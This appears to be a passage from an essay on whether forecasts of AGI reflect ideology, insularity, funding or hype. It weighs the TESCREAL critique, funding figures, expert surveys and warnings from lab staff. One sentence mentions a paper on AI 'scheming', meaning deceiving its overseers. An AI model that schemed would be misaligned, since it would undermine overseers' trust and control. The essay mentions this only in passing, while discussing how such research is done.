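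Gebru and Torres say much less about when AGI will arrive. They point out that earlier attempts to build it mostly failed and did harm, and they ask why people are trying. They also argue that a system meant to do everything has no defined purpose, so nobody can design tests of what it should and should not do. They call promises of an AGI utopia and warnings of an AGI apocalypse "two sides of the same coin", and say the race to build AGI is neither science nor engineering. These arguments do not rule out the race succeeding.

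The ideology might even help its own forecasts come true, since investment pays for chips and researchers. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) analyses two essays from the AI industry that present AGI as the next in a long sequence of historical ages, as if nobody had chosen it. But particular firms and investors are making choices that they could reverse. Anyone who forecasts a short timeline assumes they won't, and forecasters who leave that assumption unstated make AGI look more inevitable than their own models imply.

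### Does the bundle hold together?

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied in 2023 with *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They argue that critics, like conspiracy theorists, have tied together several different philosophies and blamed a Silicon Valley elite for promoting them. Both defend a left-wing futurism, and Hughes runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. They returned to the subject in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), where the questions included whether technology is really advancing rapidly, which transhumanists can evidently treat as an open question.

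Calling the TESCREAL argument a "conspiracy theory" is too strong, because the connections are public and nearly every label in the acronym fits Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Ozy Brennan makes a more careful objection in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, conceding that the bundle identifies assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying AI will kill people it could have saved, but both believe that human minds are not unique, that AI is one of the most important technologies and that the future will soon become very strange. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

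Brennan complains that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them. Many effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in transhumanism or settling space. Gebru and Torres do say in their paper that not everyone working towards AGI shares the ideologies, and that some people do not know how close they are to them. But the more exceptions they allow, the less the bundle explains about any particular forecaster.

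A shared ideology also cannot explain why people who hold it disagree. In 2021 Kokotajlo and Lifland belonged to the same circles, yet their median forecasts were about thirty years apart, and Kokotajlo's own had moved by more than that since 2018. Transhumanist reading may explain why someone starts forecasting AGI, but not the date they choose.

Brennan thinks the real dispute between Torres and longtermists is about facts. Someone who thinks AI might cause extinction within thirty years will worry more about AI than about climate change, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. Torres is also pessimistic about technology. Brennan quotes an article in which Torres writes that, at the present rate of development, a global catastrophe is almost certainly a matter of time, and notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research. That position puts Torres, one of the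 bundle's main critics, close to one of its main members.

The EA Forum post *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* traces Gebru and Torres's own language about millenarianism to theological and political arguments of the early and mid-twentieth century. If unflattering origins were reason enough to dismiss the forecasts, this criticism of them could be dismissed on the same grounds.

### A secular religion?

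Gebru and Torres call the bundle a secular religion, with a paradise, an apocalypse and a small group of people who believe they must save everyone else. Gebru adds that it suits billionaires, because it gives them a reason to spend their money and intellect on saving humanity and lets them ignore the people they exploit. For a long time, many computer scientists had a similar impression. Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher, recalls in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that academics were as suspicious of AI safety as they would be of someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

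Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) develops the comparison for general readers. He describes an ideology of technological salvation that reduces every problem to one that technology can solve, promises an escape from all limits, including death, and is profitable for the people who promote it. Grba's survey places speculation about AGI in a similar tradition of prophecy. *ASI as the New God* (2024) raises a different concern, that the public will come to treat an AI's pronouncements as infallible. It recommends teaching critical thinking and making AI systems more transparent, measures that would be sensible whether or not the forecasts are right.

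The forecasts resemble religion in the way that any warning of disaster with a remedy does. Climate scientists also describe a future catastrophe and ask people to make sacrifices to avoid it. Brennan adds that atheists have looked for purpose in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and sees nothing sinister in that.

A better way to tell prophecy from forecasting is to see how believers respond when events go against them. Kokotajlo and Lifland publish probabilities and have moved their dates in both directions. The comparison to prophecy fits Yudkowsky and Soares better, since they have not said in advance which observations would lower their confidence in doom. Becker's scientific objections, such as his point that exponential trends eventually end, do not depend on that comparison. Nobody disputes that such trends end, but people disagree about whether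 the trend in AI will end before AI can do most intellectual work.

### A community that trains its own forecasters

Insularity is easier to investigate than ideology. The main study is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), in which Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues asked how the people concerned with AI safety maintain themselves as a community. They examined web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

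The activities reinforce one another. Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary computer-science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, decides to work on risks from AI and gets a job building language models at a technology company. Forecasts help to recruit such people, some of whom then produce forecasts and research that attract others. In the podcast *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency*, Ahmed argues that the community keeps reproducing its own sense of urgency, partly out of an American fear that China will build AGI first.

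*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws a warning about monoculture from the study by Ahmed and colleagues. It also notes the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and proposes a code of conduct requiring researchers to document their work and share it publicly. These are reasonable precautions, but Ahmed and colleagues describe how the community sustains its beliefs and do not measure whether those beliefs are accurate. Climate scientists and cancer researchers also have career paths, specialist meetings and prizes, so these features alone do not show that the community distorts its members' judgement. Showing that would require comparing its forecasts with those of similar people outside it.

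Some members of these communities think insularity does shape their views. In the LessWrong post *aog's Shortform*, aog finds people's views on AGI "suspiciously correlated", as though they spread through social networks and popular writing more than through independent reasoning. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interview series published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the interviewer asked people in the field about its mistakes, and one answer was that it had too little independent thought.

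Agreement among forecasters is stronger evidence when they reached their views separately. A listener might give AGI by some date a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and think that each forecaster who independently agrees should double those odds. Five such forecasters would raise the odds to 8 to 1, or 89%. If four of the five had copied the other one, the odds should rise only to 1 to 2, or 33%. The communities' best-known forecasters fall somewhere between these cases. They have published much of their reasoning, but Lifland, Cotra and Kokotajlo have all described being influenced by the people around them.

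### Forums, funders and peer review

Transformer, a publication about AI, describes the field as small and homogeneous but gives no figures for its members' sex, class or nationality. It does document how closely they live and work together, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues, friends and partners work for the same few non-profits, grant-makers and AI companies. METR, whose time horizons are the most important data for the timelines, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and has hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours.

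These ties may bias METR, but it has also published results that are inconvenient for people with short timelines, including its 2025 finding that AI made experienced programmers slower. Anyone who suspects bias can also examine METR's tasks and methods, which is how critics learned about the limitations of its human time estimates.

The charge that the field relies on forum posts over peer review is largely true. David Krueger, an AI professor, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. Their reasons included already working with everyone they wanted to talk to and not knowing how to write machine-learning papers. New members of the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective forum related to LessWrong, have to earn the trust of existing members, even if they work on alignment professionally. Some academics complain that researchers trained in this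 environment rediscover published methods.

The field has two answers to the charge of insularity. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) says that AI safety grew up outside universities because most mainstream AI researchers dismissed it, so critics cannot fairly treat its separation as entirely its own choice. The second answer is that academic publishing is too slow for AI. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Researchers across machine learning have moved to preprints for the same reason, and overworked reviewers increasingly leave their reviewing to ChatGPT.

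Peer review would also have done little to improve the forecasts unless a reviewer had run the code, as titotal did with the *AI 2027* model. The AI Futures Project paid titotal for finding errors, which a closed sect would be unlikely to do. However, titotal accepts the communities' view that forecasting is a matter of models and data, and argues in their terms. A community can welcome corrections to a calculation and still give little attention to people who question whether anyone should make it. Transformer quotes a paper on deceptive "scheming" by AI that warns of this kind of blind spot. The paper compares today's researchers with the scientists who studied language in apes fifty years ago and read too much into what they saw. It also notes that a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected AGI soon wrote most of the papers it criticises.

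### Did money create the forecasts?

Funding for AI safety is highly concentrated. Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups concerned with transformative AI, according to Transformer, whose main funder is also Coefficient Giving. The field received about $180 million in total in 2024, by the podcast count cited earlier, so Coefficient Giving probably supplies a large share. Bankman-Fried was another large donor until his company collapsed in 2022. Gebru said in 2023 that he had supplied most of the money invested in Anthropic.

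The forecasts are much older than this money, so the money cannot have created the idea. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which Norbert Wiener, a founder of the study of automatic control, warned that increasingly capable machines brought the catastrophe of machine dominance nearer. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, and Vinge gave his dates in 1993. When his institute had few donors, more than a decade before Open Philanthropy's large grants, Yudkowsky expected AI to surpass people by 2020.

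Funding can change how common the belief that AGI will come soon is among professional forecasters. Suppose 1,000 people are qualified to work on AI safety, and 100 of them expect AGI soon. If half of those 100 get funding, and only 5% of the others do, the field will have 50 people who expect AGI soon and 45 who don't. A belief held by one in ten qualified people becomes the majority view among the professionals, without anyone lying or changing their mind. Some of this selection needn't reflect bias by funders, since people who think AGI is distant have less reason to apply.

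The forecasts of Open Philanthropy's own researchers are evidence against the idea that funders mainly rewarded early dates, since these researchers would have been the obvious people to supply them. Most people in the field now think Cotra's forecast was too late, and Soares thought Carlsmith's estimate of the risk was far too low. Bankman-Fried's fall was also an imperfect test of the role of money. One of the largest sources of funding disappeared within weeks, and Ahmed and colleagues report that the community was "still going strong", but ChatGPT appeared in the same month and other donors remained.

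### Alarm as advertising

A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that the product is powerful. Transformer uses the term "safety-washing" for one version of this, in which executives warn of catastrophe, present their own company as the responsible one and conclude that it must build the dangerous system before anyone worse does. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, at about the time he was setting up his own AI company. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) adds that uncertain futures can justify opposite policies. OpenAI cites "massive risks" as a reason for its mission, while Andreessen describes slowing AI as a form of murder because of the lives AI might have saved.

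Yet the people who control what AI companies publish do not seem to think that alarming people is good for business. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, legal and communications staff who searched research for unflattering implications. A former OpenAI researcher said claims about AI's dangers had to meet a much higher standard than claims about how good it would become. If these accounts are right, commercial pressure favours announcements of rapid progress and discourages publishing specific evidence of harm.

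Money could still bias timelines, because hopeful and alarming forecasts both say that AI will soon be very powerful, and either can attract investors. That gives outsiders a reason to discount an executive's date for AGI, whether he expects it to go well or badly. The same suspicion does not fit MIRI, which wants governments to shut down the research that AI companies promote to investors. It is hard to see what an AI company would gain from that.

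### What people outside the communities expect

If insularity produced the forecasts, researchers with few ties to the communities should find them absurd. The largest body of evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences. It asked them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and separately when machines could fully automate every occupation.

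| Survey | Respondents | Even chance that machines outdo people at every task | Even chance that every occupation can be automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The survey's dates for tasks are well within the range that critics call speculative, but they were much later than the communities' best-known forecasts. A few months after the 2023 survey, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 and Lifland's was 2038. Insularity might explain some of the gap between the survey and these forecasts, though the definitions differ, and researchers outside the communities also moved their date for tasks forward, by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

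The answers depend heavily on the wording. The 2023 survey's date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people is 69 years earlier than its date for machines that can do every job, although jobs are made of tasks and the first machines could presumably do every job too. People also give later dates when asked how likely AI is by a given year than when asked for the year by which it has a given chance of arriving. In 2023 the median probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power was 5%, but it was 10% when the question specified that this would happen because people could not control AI. A catastrophe with one specified cause cannot be more likely than the same catastrophe from any cause.

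Such inconsistencies mean that most respondents had no settled forecast, so the surveys are poor evidence for the 2047 date. They are better evidence that concern had spread well beyond the rationalist community. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. However, only about one in seven of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. Katja Grace, who led the surveys, also belongs to the rationalist community, although others can read her questions and judge whether they are fair.

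Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are harder to explain as products of the community. Both helped invent the methods behind modern AI, and both began warning publicly in 2023 that it might lead to human extinction and were still doing so in 2026. Torres, a former longtermist, told Truthdig that the movement had struggled to interest people like Hinton and Bengio in superintelligence. Gebru agrees that neither man belonged to the TESCREAL bundle. But she attributes Bengio's change of mind to a conversation with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and points out that Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI.

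Contact with believers may have helped change the minds of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but both had heard the arguments long before without accepting them. The obvious difference by 2023 was the performance of large language models. The two men's change of mind is therefore better evidence than the views of people who entered the field already convinced. But they are only two people, and their views are well known partly because the change was so striking. Experts in neural networks also disagree with one another. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for the same line of research, thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence and rejects the talk of extinction. Kyunghyun Cho, who once worked under Bengio, has blamed effective altruism and similar ideologies for the alarm.

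Warnings from inside AI laboratories have become more frequent. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had begun to improve itself across the industry, and he called on companies to coordinate the speed of progress. The same month, NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. He left before his shares in the company vested, so money is a poor explanation for his warning.

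His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence that he reached his view independently. Many people join these companies because they already expect AGI, often after going through the training programmes and forums that Ahmed and colleagues describe. Once there, they work with others who made the same choice, and most of them own shares that will be worth more if investors agree with them. The journalist Jasmine Sun, in an interview with Qureshi, found that their motives vary. They include sincere optimism, a belief that technology cannot be stopped, fear of joining a "permanent underclass" and a wish to build humanity's successor, and none of these would lead someone to expect slow progress.

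Laboratory staff do have one advantage over Hinton, Bengio and the surveyed researchers, in that they see models months before anyone else. Their accounts of what an unreleased model did in a particular test can therefore contain new information, and outside evaluators can check them if the company gives them access. If a hundred employees all expect AGI by 2030, their agreement is weaker evidence than a hundred independent forecasts would be, because most of them have seen the same results and discussed them with one another.
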